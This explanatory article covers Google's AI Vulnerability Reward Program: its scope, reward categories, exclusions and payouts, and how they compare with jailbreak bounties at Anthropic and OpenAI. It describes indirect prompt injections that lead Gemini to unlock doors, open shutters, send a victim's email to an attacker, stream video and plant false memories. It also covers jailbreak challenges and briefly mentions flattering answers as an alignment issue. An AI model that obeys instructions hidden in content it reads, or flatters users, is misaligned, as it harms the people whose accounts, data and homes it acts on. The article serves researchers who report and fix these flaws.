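# Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program: scope, rewards and results since its 2025 launch

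## What the program is and why Google separated it from its other bug bounties

Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP) pays outsiders who find certain flaws in the company's generative AI products and report them privately. The products include the Gemini chatbot and the AI features in Search and Gmail. The program opened on 6 October 2025. Google had already been paying for such reports for two years under a program meant for a different kind of problem.

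A vulnerability reward program, or VRP, is Google's name for a bug bounty. In a bug bounty, a company publishes rules on which of its products people may probe and which kinds of flaw they should report. Someone who finds such a flaw tells the company instead of publishing or selling the discovery. The company checks the report, fixes the problem, and pays the finder, who usually also gets public credit. Researchers who find nothing are not paid for their time.

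### Google's bounties since 2010

Google announced its first bug bounty on 28 January 2010, for Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser. In the Chromium Blog post *Encouraging More Chromium Security Research* (2010), Chris Evans of the Chrome security team called it an experiment and credited Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, with running such a program first. The basic reward was $500, the same as Mozilla's, and a bug that a panel of five found particularly severe or clever could earn $1,337. Google paid only the first person to report a flaw, and only if it did not already know about the flaw.

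In November of that year Google extended the offer to its web applications. Researchers had to report privately and could attack only accounts they controlled, and the top reward rose to $3,133.70, according to The Register (2010). Google staff guessed they would get about ten valid reports in the first week. They got 43 reports, Adam Mein of Google's security team recalled in *Celebrating one year of web vulnerability research* (2012). By February 2012 more than 200 people had reported over 1,100 genuine issues, of which 730 earned a reward, and Google had paid out more than $410,000.

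According to Mein, the vast majority of the early reporters had never filed a bug with Google before it offered money. Evans had conceded in 2010 that existing contributors would probably continue regardless, so a bounty is worth its cost largely because it draws in new people. Publicity may also have attracted some of them. Roughly half of the rewarded bugs were in software from some 50 companies that Google had acquired, which suggests that outsiders were looking where Google's own engineers had looked least.

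Google later added programs for Android and Google's devices, Google Cloud, open-source projects, and abuse, each with its own rules. Researchers therefore have to work out which program covers a finding before reporting it. Google advises anyone in doubt to use the main program, the Google and Alphabet VRP.

### Security vulnerabilities and abuse issues

The main program covers security vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an attacker cross a boundary the product is meant to enforce. These flaws need to be fixed. For example, it would be a vulnerability if changing one digit in a web address opened a stranger's shopping list.

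In an abuse issue, a feature works as designed but lacks safeguards, so someone can use it to cause harm without breaking a security boundary. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, in the version that applied before the AI VRP opened, give the example of an app that lets people check which of their contacts already use it. Someone could look up millions of numbers to build a spam list, and the remedy is to limit lookups rather than remove a feature that other people use. Another example is a previously undetected way of posting enough fake reviews on Google Maps to change a listing's rating. A report that only pointed to a business with suspicious ratings would not qualify, because it would not describe a technique.

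Abuse reports also take longer to judge. Google warned that they may take more than a week because reviewers have to work out how a real attack would unfold and what would motivate the attackers.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Generative AI does not fit neatly into this division. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is processing as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish between them. Anyone who can add text to that stream may be able to steer the model, using a technique called prompt injection.

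In direct prompt injection, a user types instructions that make a model ignore its rules in that user's own session, such as telling a shop's customer-service bot to forget its script and answer only in rhyme. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content it was trained to refuse. For example, a user might claim to need a rude limerick for a play to get one from a model that refuses to write insults. The terms overlap because "direct injection" refers to the source of the instruction and "jailbreak" to the resulting output. In both cases, the person typing is the only one in the session.

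In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads for the victim, such as an email or a calendar invitation. heise online's *Google*, a German report on the 2025 launch, gives a fairly mild example in which an attacker plants a manipulated Google Calendar entry that opens the victim's smart shutters or turns the lights on and off. Google's own examples are more serious. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* mentions an injection that makes Google Home unlock a door, and another that summarizes all of a person's email and sends the summary to the attacker.

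Press coverage of the launch blurred this distinction. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* listed "prompt injections" as out of scope, but only direct ones are excluded. In *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*, a talk at the DEF CON 34 security conference in 2026, Google employees Kotheimer and Di Bartolo described addressing data theft and rogue actions "caused by indirect prompt injection" as part of the program's purpose. Google uses "rogue action" to mean an attack that changes a victim's account or data with a clear security impact.

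A bounty program that sorts reports into security vulnerabilities and abuse issues will have trouble classifying the calendar attack. It looks like a vulnerability because an outsider ends up controlling something in another person's home. But the assistant is also doing what its designers intended when it reads the calendar and operates the shutters. There may be no single faulty line of code to repair, and the remedy may well be a safeguard, such as asking the user to confirm.

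### The 2023 commitments and criteria

Google decided to pay for reports of AI flaws after it and six other US companies made voluntary commitments that the White House announced on 21 July 2023, as the Associated Press reported in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023). The fourth of the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) concerns the discovery of weaknesses by outsiders. Companies could set up bounties, contests or prizes, or add AI systems to their existing bug bounties. Google added AI to its existing bounties. The commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, and the Associated Press noted that nobody had specified who would hold the companies to account.

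In August 2023, Google took part in a public event at DEF CON where thousands of outside researchers could look for problems in generative AI. It announced its new bounty terms on 26 October. Two Google vice presidents, Richardson and Hansen (2023), justified the terms in *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI* by saying that generative AI raises different concerns from traditional digital security. They named unfair bias, model manipulation and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Of these three, Google would pay only for reports of model manipulation. The criteria that Google (2023) published the same day ruled out hallucinations and did not mention bias.

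Google based the criteria on the work of its AI Red Team, employees who test the company's own systems by attacking them. There were five classes of attack.

| Attack class | What the attacker does | What Google accepted | What Google turned away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt attacks | Writes prompts that steer a model in ways the application's designers did not intend | Injections invisible to victims that change their accounts or assets; injections into tools whose answers feed decisions directly affecting victims; extraction of a model's hidden starting prompt, if it contains sensitive information | Jailbreaks, hallucinations and other bad content in the user's own session |
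| Training data extraction | Gets a model to reproduce its training examples word for word | Sensitive, non-public information | Public or non-sensitive material |
| Model manipulation | Plants a hidden trigger (a "backdoor") in a model, or tampers with its training data | Cases where the model's output changes a victim's account or data | Cases without that effect |
| Adversarial perturbation | Feeds a model an input that reliably produces a highly unexpected output | Misclassification in a security control that an attacker could exploit | Errors with no feasible path to harm |
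| Model theft | Extracts a model's architecture or its weights, the numbers it learned in training | Exact details of a confidential model | Inexact copies, or details of models that are not confidential |

In nearly every row, the decision depends on whether someone other than the attacker could be harmed. A photo app that mistakes a cat for a loaf of bread is wrong but harmless. A filter that reliably lets a malicious file through when a few odd characters are added harms other people, and model theft harms Google itself.

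Google's criteria used "membership inference" as another name for training data extraction, but researchers generally use that term for a weaker attack that reveals only whether a given record was in the training data.

A catch-all clause covered any other flaw in an AI tool that met the usual criteria for a security or abuse issue. Google would not pay for problems it already knew about, apparent copyright infringement, or harm people could already do with other tools.

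The White House text gives "unsafe behaviors" as its only example of a weakness worth rewarding, and a successful jailbreak is a clear example of such behavior. Google sent jailbreak reports to a separate, unpaid channel. That reading of the promise is narrow but probably permissible, since the text let companies add AI systems to an existing bounty and did not specify the terms. Google exceeded its promise in another respect, because its criteria covered its AI products generally and not just models beyond the 2023 frontier.

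### The launch of October 2025

Google put its 2023 AI criteria in the rules of the Abuse VRP, which was an odd place for them. Those rules began by contrasting abuse risks with security vulnerabilities, yet further down the same page Google said the AI criteria covered "traditional security vulnerabilities as well as risks specific to AI systems". A researcher who leaked a victim's email through indirect prompt injection had found what most people would call a security vulnerability, but the criteria for it were in the rules covering abuse such as fake reviews and spam lists.

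TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* quotes Jason Parsons and Zak Bennett, the Google security engineering managers who explained the new program, as saying that "the scope of AI rewards wasn't always clear" and that there was confusion about how Google handled AI-related abuse issues. They still called the earlier arrangement "a huge success" for the company's work with AI researchers. Google had by then paid more than $430,000 for AI-related reports. The complaints came at least partly from researchers, since Google designed the new program around feedback from participants in the old one, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

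*How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025), written by two Google security executives, announced the AI VRP alongside two other projects. The Secure AI Framework 2.0 extends Google's guidance on protecting AI systems to autonomous agents. Under the framework, agents should have human controllers, limited powers and observable actions. CodeMender, an agent built on Google's Gemini models, traces software vulnerabilities to their cause and writes patches for humans to approve. According to heise online, it produced 72 fixes to open-source projects in six months.

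The most visible change was a separate program for AI reports. Kotsovinos and Flynn said that AI issues previously covered by the Abuse VRP had moved to the new program, which had a single set of rules.

Google also clarified the program's scope. It now counts an issue as AI-related when interaction with a language model or other generative system is "an integral part of the vulnerability or abuse issue", as quoted by Infosecurity Magazine. An ordinary web flaw on a Gemini page would therefore seem to fall outside the program. Google restated that complaints about content, including jailbreaks, should go through each product's feedback button.

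Google's main program prices security flaws by the class of bug and the sensitivity of the web domain where it occurs. The Abuse VRP priced reports by combining the probability of an attack with the damage it could do. The same injection could therefore have earned two different rewards, depending on whether it was labeled security or abuse. The AI VRP puts security and abuse rewards in one table, sorted by type of harm and by product. The old distinction remains in the codes for its eight categories, S1 and S2 and A1 to A6, where the letters evidently stand for security and abuse.

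A single panel now judges all reports and will pay "the highest reward possible across the abuse and security tables", according to Google, as quoted by SecurityWeek. Researchers therefore no longer lose money by filing a finding under the less generous category.

Researchers still have to choose between programs for some reports. AI features in the Chrome browser have reward categories in Chrome's own program, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. Flaws in Google's open-source projects go to the AI VRP if they are closely linked to its AI products, and otherwise mostly to the open-source bounty. This second boundary has become more important since 1 October 2026, when Google stopped taking most new reports to the open-source program until 2027. Google blamed a surge of automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (quoted in Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends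 Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). It encouraged the people affected to try its other reward programs, so some of them may now be submitting reports to the AI VRP.

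## Deciding whether a finding qualifies

To earn a reward from the AI VRP, a researcher has to show that a finding is an AI issue and that it causes one of eight kinds of harm. Google excludes several well-known problems, including jailbreaks, which some of its competitors pay for under certain conditions.

### What counts as an AI issue

Google requires that interaction with a generative system be integral to the flaw. One way to apply this test is to imagine the product without its model. If changing a digit in a web address opened another user's saved Gemini chats, the report would belong in Google's main program, even though Gemini is an AI product, because a shopping-list app with the same bug would leak its lists in the same way. If an attacker's email got Gemini to send those chats to the attacker, the flaw would be an AI issue, because the attack works only if a model reads the email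 and follows its instructions.

The test concerns how an attack works, whereas the eight categories mostly concern its effects. Prompt injection is a method, so none of the categories is named after it. Google pays for a prompt injection that unlocks a victim's front door, but not if the same technique only makes Gemini answer in rhyme.

### Rogue actions and data exfiltration

The top category, S1, covers rogue actions, such as a prompt injection that unlocks a door. A change to a victim's account or data counts only if it has "a clear security impact", as TechRadar quotes Google. Changes to the researcher's own account do not count.

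The best-known real case is the research behind the calendar attack on smart shutters. In *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), Nassi, Cohen and Yair examined what a stranger could do to someone's Gemini assistant by hiding instructions in an email, calendar event or Google Docs file shared with that person. The instructions took effect when the victim made an everyday request, such as asking Gemini to read out recent emails.

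The researchers analyzed five kinds of threat and scored each attack for likelihood and impact. For likelihood, they considered what an attacker would need: a graduate's level of skill, a laptop, the victim's email address and less than a day of preparation. They rated every attack "very likely" except phishing (tricking people into giving up their details), because it requires much more cooperation from the victim. The ratings describe how easy the attacks would be, not how often criminals had tried them.

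The results varied in seriousness. Gemini deleted events from a victim's calendar. According to *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026), a follow-up by SafeBreach, the security company that took part in the original research, it also operated connected windows, lights and a boiler, opened web addresses that could reveal the victim's location, and started a Zoom call that streamed the victim's video. Opening someone's windows remotely is clearly a rogue action, but the Zoom call might fit better under data exfiltration, since the harm comes from what the attacker sees.

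Google strengthened Gemini's defenses in response, but SafeBreach reported a way around them on 17 August 2025. Google confirmed on 14 November that it had mitigated the new attacks too. SafeBreach sent the August report before the AI VRP opened, so the case does not show how the new panel would have classified it. The new attacks suggest that fixing one injection leaves room for others, so Google has a reason to keep paying for attacks of a kind it has already seen.

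Sensitive data exfiltration (S2) covers attacks that leak a victim's personal or other sensitive information without the victim's approval. One example is the injection that sends an attacker a summary of someone's email. Approval matters because assistants routinely send information to other people at the user's request, such as emailing a summary to a colleague.

Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025), published a week before the program opened, describes three flaws the security company found in Gemini tools. One was in Cloud Assist, which helps customers manage Google's cloud services. Attackers could have used some of them to obtain private data, such as a user's saved information and location. Google has since fixed all three.

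### The six abuse categories

The other six categories have codes beginning with A. The examples for A3 and A4 are Google's own, and the others are illustrations.

| Code | Category | What qualifies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Phishing enablement | Planting web-page code on a Google-branded site, where it persists and other users see it. The page must lack a "user-generated content" warning and make a convincing phishing attack possible | A fake sign-in form that appears on a page an AI tool generated |
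| A2 | Model theft | Extracting the parameters, or weights, of a confidential model | Copying the parameters of an unreleased Gemini model |
| A3 | Context manipulation | Making a hidden, lasting change to what a victim's assistant takes into account, without much involvement from the victim | A calendar invitation that plants a false memory |
| A4 | Access control bypass with limited security impact | Obtaining data that should be off limits but is not sensitive | A campus lunch menu |
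| A5 | Unauthorized product usage | Turning on features that run on Google's servers without authorization | Using a paid feature from a free account |
| A6 | Cross-user denial of service | Persistently stopping an AI product from working for someone else | A shared file that leaves the recipient's assistant unable to answer anything |

The letters S and A only loosely follow Google's old distinction between security vulnerabilities and abuse issues. Bypassing an access control would ordinarily count as a security vulnerability, but it is classed as A4 when the exposed data is something like a lunch menu, because the exposure does little harm. If the same flaw exposed medical records, the finding would presumably move up to S2. A researcher who bypasses an access control therefore has good reason to establish what kinds of data the flaw exposes, as far as the rules allow.

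Model theft fits awkwardly with the AI-issue test. An attacker might extract a model's parameters by sending it carefully chosen questions, in which case interaction with the model is integral to the attack. But an attacker who found the parameters in an unsecured storage folder would never have interacted with the model, so the report would seem to belong in the main program, even though the leak would be serious.

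Context manipulation is the newest problem on the list, because it depends on assistants that remember things between conversations. A false memory can do damage long after the victim has deleted the message that planted it. The security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that hidden instructions could plant such memories in Gemini, and reported this to Google in December 2024. According to Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, Google classified it as an abuse risk with low likelihood and low impact, although the product team might still fix it. Rehberger countered that even if such attacks were rare, they could significantly affect an individual, because false memories could influence their later conversations and decisions.

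Google made that assessment under the earlier rules. Context manipulation now has its own category, so a planted memory can earn a reward even if the researcher doesn't demonstrate a further attack with it, such as stealing something or unlocking a door.

### What Google will not pay for

Google excludes direct prompt injection, jailbreaks, hallucinations and alignment issues from the program. An alignment issue occurs when a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend, such as by praising a user's bad business plan. Reports of these problems go through each product's feedback function and earn no reward.

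Google had excluded jailbreaks since 2023, but some coverage of the 2025 launch still misstated the scope. Infosecurity Magazine, like SecurityWeek, wrongly reported that prompt injections in general were out of scope. OODA Loop made the opposite mistake, reporting that Google was offering up to $30,000 for finding "prompt injections, jailbreaks, and alignment issues". The first mistake is probably more harmful, since it could discourage someone from reporting an indirect injection that leaks other people's email.

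Google mainly argues that a bounty is the wrong tool for content problems. A bounty is meant to provide "timely, valuable rewards" for individual reports, in Google's words, quoted by SecurityWeek. Content problems call for long-term work on trends across many reports, and a single report may not lead to a fix. Kotsovinos and Flynn add that the feedback function records details safety teams need to diagnose the behavior and retrain the model, such as the model version and the user's context.

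The point about details is weaker, because a bounty form could ask for the same information. The difficulty of rewarding individual reports is more serious. A model that writes an insulting limerick when told it is for a play will probably write another when told it is for a film, and Google would have to decide whether those were two flaws or one. The usual rule of paying only the first reporter is hard to apply when it is unclear whether two reports describe the same flaw.

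### The case for paying for jailbreaks

A jailbreak can still harm people outside the conversation, for example if a model explains how to make a biological weapon. Anthropic and OpenAI have both offered money for jailbreaks of this kind, and they defined what counts as a flaw by setting a narrow target in advance.

Anthropic first tried this on a prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers, which filter a model's inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a test in which participants received ten forbidden questions and could win up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, here meaning a technique that got detailed answers to all ten. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded.

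A public challenge in February 2025 had a different result. Within about a week, four teams had earned a total of $55,000 for universal, near-universal or multiple jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. The challenge drew 339 researchers, who logged more than 300,000 chat interactions. HackerOne sells bug-bounty services and published the account as a customer success story, so it is not a neutral judge of whether the exercise strengthened Anthropic's defenses. Still, given the payouts, anyone relying on the first test alone would have overestimated how hard the filters were to beat, although the two tests did not use identical systems.

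Anthropic continued to pay for jailbreaks, offering up to $25,000 in May 2025 for universal jailbreaks on an unreleased system, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. It sought jailbreaks that could help someone misuse the model on topics related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

On 9 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its bounty for jailbreaks in biology would become permanent, and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000. It may also pay smaller sums for partial successes. Researchers have to apply, and those it accepts must sign a nondisclosure agreement. The agreement keeps dangerous techniques from spreading, but makes it harder for outsiders to learn how well the safeguards work.

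Contests are another way of paying for jailbreaks. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the company relaunched its contest in October 2026, with $300,000 in prizes for people who develop ways to jailbreak leading companies' models. With a standing offer, nobody can predict how many valid reports will arrive, and a fixed prize fund avoids this risk.

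None of these companies has promised to pay for every jailbreak. OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, much as Google's does. According to OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty*, other flaws may earn a reward case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Ordinary jailbreaks rarely have such a remedy, and Google makes a similar argument.

There is also no agreed way to rank jailbreaks by severity. Anthropic acknowledged this in 2026 when it proposed a severity framework, and it opened a HackerOne channel for reporting jailbreaks that get its Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks. A panel that had to set rewards for every kind of jailbreak would have little basis for choosing the amounts.

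Google's objection is therefore persuasive for jailbreaks in general but much less so for the most dangerous ones. With a fixed list of forbidden questions, judges can tell whether an entry has succeeded, and the company learns something useful even if nobody wins. Google could keep trivial jailbreaks out of the AI VRP and run such a program alongside it.

### Some borderline findings

The published categories do not settle every case, so the judgments below are inferences from the rules. Google's panel could disagree with any of them.

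**A calendar invitation that turns on a lamp.** This is an indirect injection with a real victim, and heise online mentions lights alongside shutters when describing the top category. But turning on a lamp has no clear security impact by itself, so a report that showed only this might not qualify as a rogue action. The researcher would have a stronger case after showing, on test equipment, that the same injection could also open a door or window.

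Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes numerous real attempts to plant memories in AI assistants through "Summarize with AI" buttons. The button links to an assistant with a prompt already filled in, which tells the assistant to remember, for example, that a certain company is the best cloud provider. If this worked in Gemini, it would probably count as context manipulation, because clicking an ordinary-looking button requires little involvement from the victim. The case would be weaker if the victim had to read the prompt and press "send", because the manipulation would no longer be hidden.

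An email that makes Gemini insult its recipient would probably not fit any of the eight categories. The calendar researchers showed that an attacker could get Gemini to produce toxic content for a victim. This differs from a jailbreak because the victim did not ask for the insult, but it changes nothing in the victim's account and leaks no data. If the insults continued in later conversations, the attack might count as context manipulation.

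**A typed prompt that unlocks a paid feature** should qualify as unauthorized product usage if the feature really runs on Google's servers and the model has not simply claimed to have switched it on. This category does not require another user as the victim, since the loss is Google's. The finding looks like direct prompt injection because the researcher types instructions into their own session, but Google excludes direct injection because a bounty suits content problems badly, and free access to a paid service is not a content problem.

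Google's 2023 criteria accepted copies of a model's hidden starting prompt when the prompt contained sensitive information, but the current list has no category for them. A researcher who extracts a prompt telling Gemini to be polite and concise is therefore unlikely to earn a reward. If the prompt contained another customer's personal details, the researcher could report the leak as sensitive data exfiltration. Confidential but harmless material might qualify as a limited access control bypass.

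## Reporting a flaw and working out the reward

Researchers report qualifying flaws through Google's Bug Hunters website. The reward depends on the kind of harm, the product and the quality of the report. Google's highest base reward for an AI flaw is $20,000, which bonuses can raise to $30,000.

### What a report must contain

Anyone who reports a flaw must verify it themselves and describe a clear, in-scope threat in plain language, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Verification matters more now that anyone can ask a language model to look for bugs and forward whatever it outputs. In March 2026, Google warned of a surge in AI-generated reports, some about hallucinated bugs (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*).

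Suppose a hidden instruction in an email can make Gemini leak a victim's inbox. A good report would include the text of the email, the request that triggers the attack (such as "summarize my unread mail"), and evidence that the summary reached the attacker. Language models can respond differently to the same text, so it would also help to say how many attempts succeeded. In the February 2025 rules for its main program, Google asked for succinct reports and preferred a short proof of concept to a video about the consequences.

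In both the main program and the old Abuse VRP, researchers could attack only their own accounts and could not disrupt Google's services. The same limits presumably apply to AI products. A researcher can test an email attack by opening two accounts and using one to attack the other. Google recommends using accounts created just for testing, because it may disable them and cannot guarantee to restore them. The limits are most awkward for cross-user denial of service, because the researcher has to show that an attack would stop an AI product from working for someone else, but cannot disrupt it for real users while doing so.

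They also make it harder to prove how serious a flaw is. Google's advice is not entirely consistent. Google judges a flaw by the impact a report demonstrates, not by its potential impact. But it also tells researchers to report a problem as soon as they discover it, and promises that the panel will consider the maximum impact. It is probably safest to demonstrate one complete attack on a test account and explain briefly what else the same flaw could reach. The panel may reconsider the reward if the researcher later finds, for example, a second bug that makes the first more dangerous.

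Researchers usually forfeit the reward if they publish before Google has had a chance to fix the problem or if they report through a vulnerability broker. SQ Magazine says the AI VRP follows a 90-day disclosure window, a common arrangement in which the finder gives the company that long before going public.

### From submission to payment

Google's security engineers first assess the quality of a report and the severity and impact of the flaw, according to *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), a study of the company's programs. The engineers then pass any problems to the teams responsible for the products. Most reports contain nothing for those teams to fix, while a few reveal several bugs.

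The engineers also link bugs that have the same underlying cause. Someone who sends ten differently worded emails that all exploit one weakness in Gemini will therefore probably get one reward. Under the old abuse rules, the panel could pay once for several closely related reports, or treat a single report as several bugs.

The process can be quick. On 4 April 2025, Tenable reported a flaw that could leak information Gemini had stored about a user, including the person's name and location. Google classified it as an abuse risk the next day, filed a bug with the product team on 8 April, and awarded a bounty on 10 April. This was before the AI VRP opened, and one case is weak evidence of how long researchers usually wait.

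Because the panel promises to pay the highest amount available, a finding that fits two categories should earn the larger reward. For example, a calendar invitation could plant a false memory in Gemini that later causes the assistant to send the victim's private details to the attacker. This attack should earn $15,000 as sensitive data exfiltration, rather than the base reward of at most $5,000 for context manipulation.

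Researchers can donate their reward to an established charity, and Google has offered to double the donation. Google donates any reward left unclaimed after 12 months to a charity it chooses.

### Product tiers and base rewards

Google's flagship tier consists of the AI features in Search, the Gemini apps and the core Workspace applications. *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* (McDade, 2025) lists Gmail, Drive, Meet and Calendar among the core Workspace applications.

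The standard tier includes the coding agent Jules, non-core Workspace applications, and AI Studio, where developers experiment with Google's models. NDTV's *Google Is Offering Up To Rs 26 Lakh For Finding Bugs* also lists NotebookLM, which answers questions about documents the user supplies. The third tier, "other", covers AI integrations elsewhere in Google's products, with some exceptions.

Some AI features belong to other programs. Chrome's program handles those in the browser. The March 2025 version of Google's *Cloud Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* covers Google Cloud products but excludes Workspace. A flaw in Cloud Assist would therefore presumably go to the Cloud program, and one in Gmail's AI features to the AI VRP.

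The table shows the base rewards at the October 2025 launch. The amounts for the two security categories come from SecurityWeek, the $5,000 ceilings from McDade and Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000*, and the range for A4 and A5 from SQ Magazine.

| Code | Category | Base reward |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Rogue actions | $20,000 flagship; $15,000 standard; $10,000 other |
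| S2 | Sensitive data exfiltration | $15,000 flagship; $15,000 standard; $10,000 other |
| A1 | Phishing enablement | Up to $5,000 |
| A2 | Model theft | Up to $5,000 |
| A3 | Context manipulation | Up to $5,000 |
| A4 | Access control bypass with limited security impact | Between $100 and $5,000 |
| A5 | Unauthorized product usage | Between $100 and $5,000 |
| A6 | Cross-user denial of service | $500 flagship; $100 standard; credit instead of cash for other |

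Google has since revised its rewards for Android, Chrome and Cloud, but there seems to have been no similar announcement for AI products.

The category of flaw usually affects the reward more than the product does. A researcher who leaks sensitive data from an obscure AI feature earns $5,000 less than one who leaks it from Gmail. If the data from Gmail isn't sensitive, the reward falls by at least $10,000. Google pays the same for data exfiltration in the top two product tiers, which makes sense because a contract is just as confidential in NotebookLM as in Drive.

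### Multipliers and worked examples

Google adjusts the base reward using "the same report quality and novelty bonus multipliers as the Google VRP", according to a statement quoted in *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program* (Miliani, 2025). The multipliers can add at most half the base reward, since they raise the maximum from $20,000 to $30,000.

It is less clear how quality and novelty share that bonus. In February 2025, the main program had a multiplier only for quality:

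- 1.5 for an exceptional report, which had to explain the root cause and propose a patch or an effective mitigation
- 1 for a good report, with features such as an accurate description, a working demonstration and steps to reproduce the flaw
- 0.5 for anything worse

Google must have changed this scheme before October, when it also listed novelty. The examples below use the combined maximum of 1.5 for the best reports and the February scale for the others.

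An exceptional report might show that a calendar invitation can make Gemini unlock a victim's front door. It would use a new technique, explain why Gemini treats the invitation's text as an instruction, and suggest that the assistant ask for confirmation before it opens any lock. The base reward for a rogue action in a flagship product is $20,000, and an exceptional report could earn 1.5 times that, or $30,000.

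A researcher submits a good report of a familiar kind of attack, in which a document with hidden instructions makes NotebookLM leak the victim's other files. The description is accurate and Google can reproduce the attack. The reward is $15,000 × 1 = $15,000.

A researcher might find that an email can make Gemini leak a victim's inbox, but send Google only a screenshot and a vague account. If Google accepts this weak report and still applies the February penalty, the reward is $15,000 × 0.5 = $7,500. Writing down the steps properly would earn the full $15,000.

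The main program also has downgrades, which reduce a reward by fixed steps before Google applies the multiplier. In one of Google's examples, a bug reveals how many messages a Google Chat user sent in the past 24 hours, and the reward falls from $10,000 to $7,500 because the impact is minor. Another downgrade applies when an attack needs significant interaction from the victim. If the AI panel applies the same downgrade, an attack that works when the victim asks for an email summary should earn more than one that requires clicking through several warnings.

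### Are the rewards too low?

Google's maximum reward for an AI flaw is small compared with what it offers in its other programs. *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (ThaiCERT, 2026) reports that Android rewards rose to as much as $1.5 million in 2026. *Google Introduces $250,000 Root-in-Cloud Bug Bounty Reward* (Arghire, 2026) reports a new top reward of $250,000 for architectural flaws that give an attacker full administrative control.

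| Program | Highest reward | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Android and Google devices | $1.5 million | May 2026 |
| Cloud | $250,000 | November 2026 |
| Google and Alphabet VRP (main program) | $101,010, or $151,515 for an exceptional report | February 2025 |
| AI VRP | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | October 2025 |
| Abuse VRP | $13,337 | March 2025 |

Google's Chrome program is not as far ahead. It pays up to $20,000 for a class of serious memory bug, according to *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs* (Gangwar, 2026).

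One explanation is that Google pays the most for flaws that can do the most harm. Its main program pays $101,010 when an attacker can run commands on Google's servers, which could endanger a huge number of people at once. An indirect prompt injection usually affects only the person who opens the email or asks about the calendar.

A closer equivalent is cross-site scripting, in which an attacker runs code in a victim's browser while the victim is logged in. The main program's February 2025 rules offered $20,000, $15,000 or $10,000 for this kind of flaw in its three highest product tiers, the same amounts the AI VRP offers for rogue actions. Google seems to have decided that hijacking someone's assistant is about as serious as hijacking their browser session, which is a reasonable starting point.

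The reply is less convincing for stolen data. In the main program, a flaw that lets an attacker bypass important controls and obtain highly sensitive personal information could earn $50,000 in the top tier. Leaking the same information through Gemini earns $15,000 before bonuses, which looks too low for a prompt injection that works reliably on a large scale. Google might argue that a prompt injection requires each victim to do something, while an attacker using the other kind of flaw can go through accounts one after another without involving the victims. But the action may be as ordinary as asking for a summary of recent emails, and an attacker can send the same email to a million people.

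The AI VRP offers more for the worst attacks than its predecessor, the Abuse VRP, which paid at most $13,337. Some lesser findings can also earn more. Under the March 2025 version of the abuse table, an attack with low likelihood and low impact, which is how Google had rated Rehberger's, earned public credit but no money, whereas context manipulation can now earn up to $5,000. However, a planted memory that the old panel considered both likely and highly damaging could have earned more than $5,000, which is now the limit unless the attack also qualifies as a rogue action or a data leak.

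Higher rewards would probably bring in more serious reports. In July 2024, Google roughly tripled the top rewards in its main program. Wang and colleagues, all at Google Research, examined 957 bugs that 487 researchers submitted between January 2023 and December 2024. They compared the period before the increase with the six months after it and looked at the Abuse and open-source programs, where rewards had not changed.

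The main program, including its Cloud offshoot, received about 13 more bugs a month after the increase, a rise of roughly 37%. The evidence that higher rewards caused this rise was inconclusive. The effect was clearer for high-value bugs. Wang and colleagues found that these bugs had a high elasticity, which is the percentage change in the number of bugs divided by the percentage change in the average reward actually paid. Existing participants turned to more valuable targets. The number of newcomers did not increase, but a few of them were extremely productive.

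This is good evidence that money influences what researchers look for, although it comes from one company and from flaws mostly unrelated to generative AI. Other large companies did not raise their rewards during the period, so Google may have gained partly by drawing researchers away from them. The data also predate the recent surge in automated reports. Larger rewards could attract more of those reports too, which Google's engineers would have to read.

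Google also competes with exploit brokers, who buy flaws and resell them, often to governments. The brokers' prices for phone exploits would be a poor guide to the value of a prompt injection, because buyers want an attack that keeps working. A phone may stay vulnerable until its owner installs an update, but Google can change Gemini for everyone at once. After Tenable's April 2025 report, for example, Google rolled back the vulnerable version of the model.

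### The $5,000 ceiling for model theft

The reward for model theft is the one that least fits the idea that rewards track impact. Google's earlier rules described AI models as sensitive intellectual property and their protection as "a high priority". Yet the base reward for extracting the parameters of an unreleased Gemini model is at most $5,000, a third of what Google pays for a flaw that leaks one person's private documents from NotebookLM. Under the old abuse table, any sufficiently likely and damaging attack could earn up to $13,337, so the maximum reward for model theft may have fallen.

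Google may expect the main program, which offered up to $75,000 for unrestricted access to files or databases, to cover the most plausible ways of stealing a model. The AI VRP's category would then mostly cover attempts to reconstruct a model by querying it. Google may consider a complete extraction this way so unlikely that the size of the reward hardly matters.

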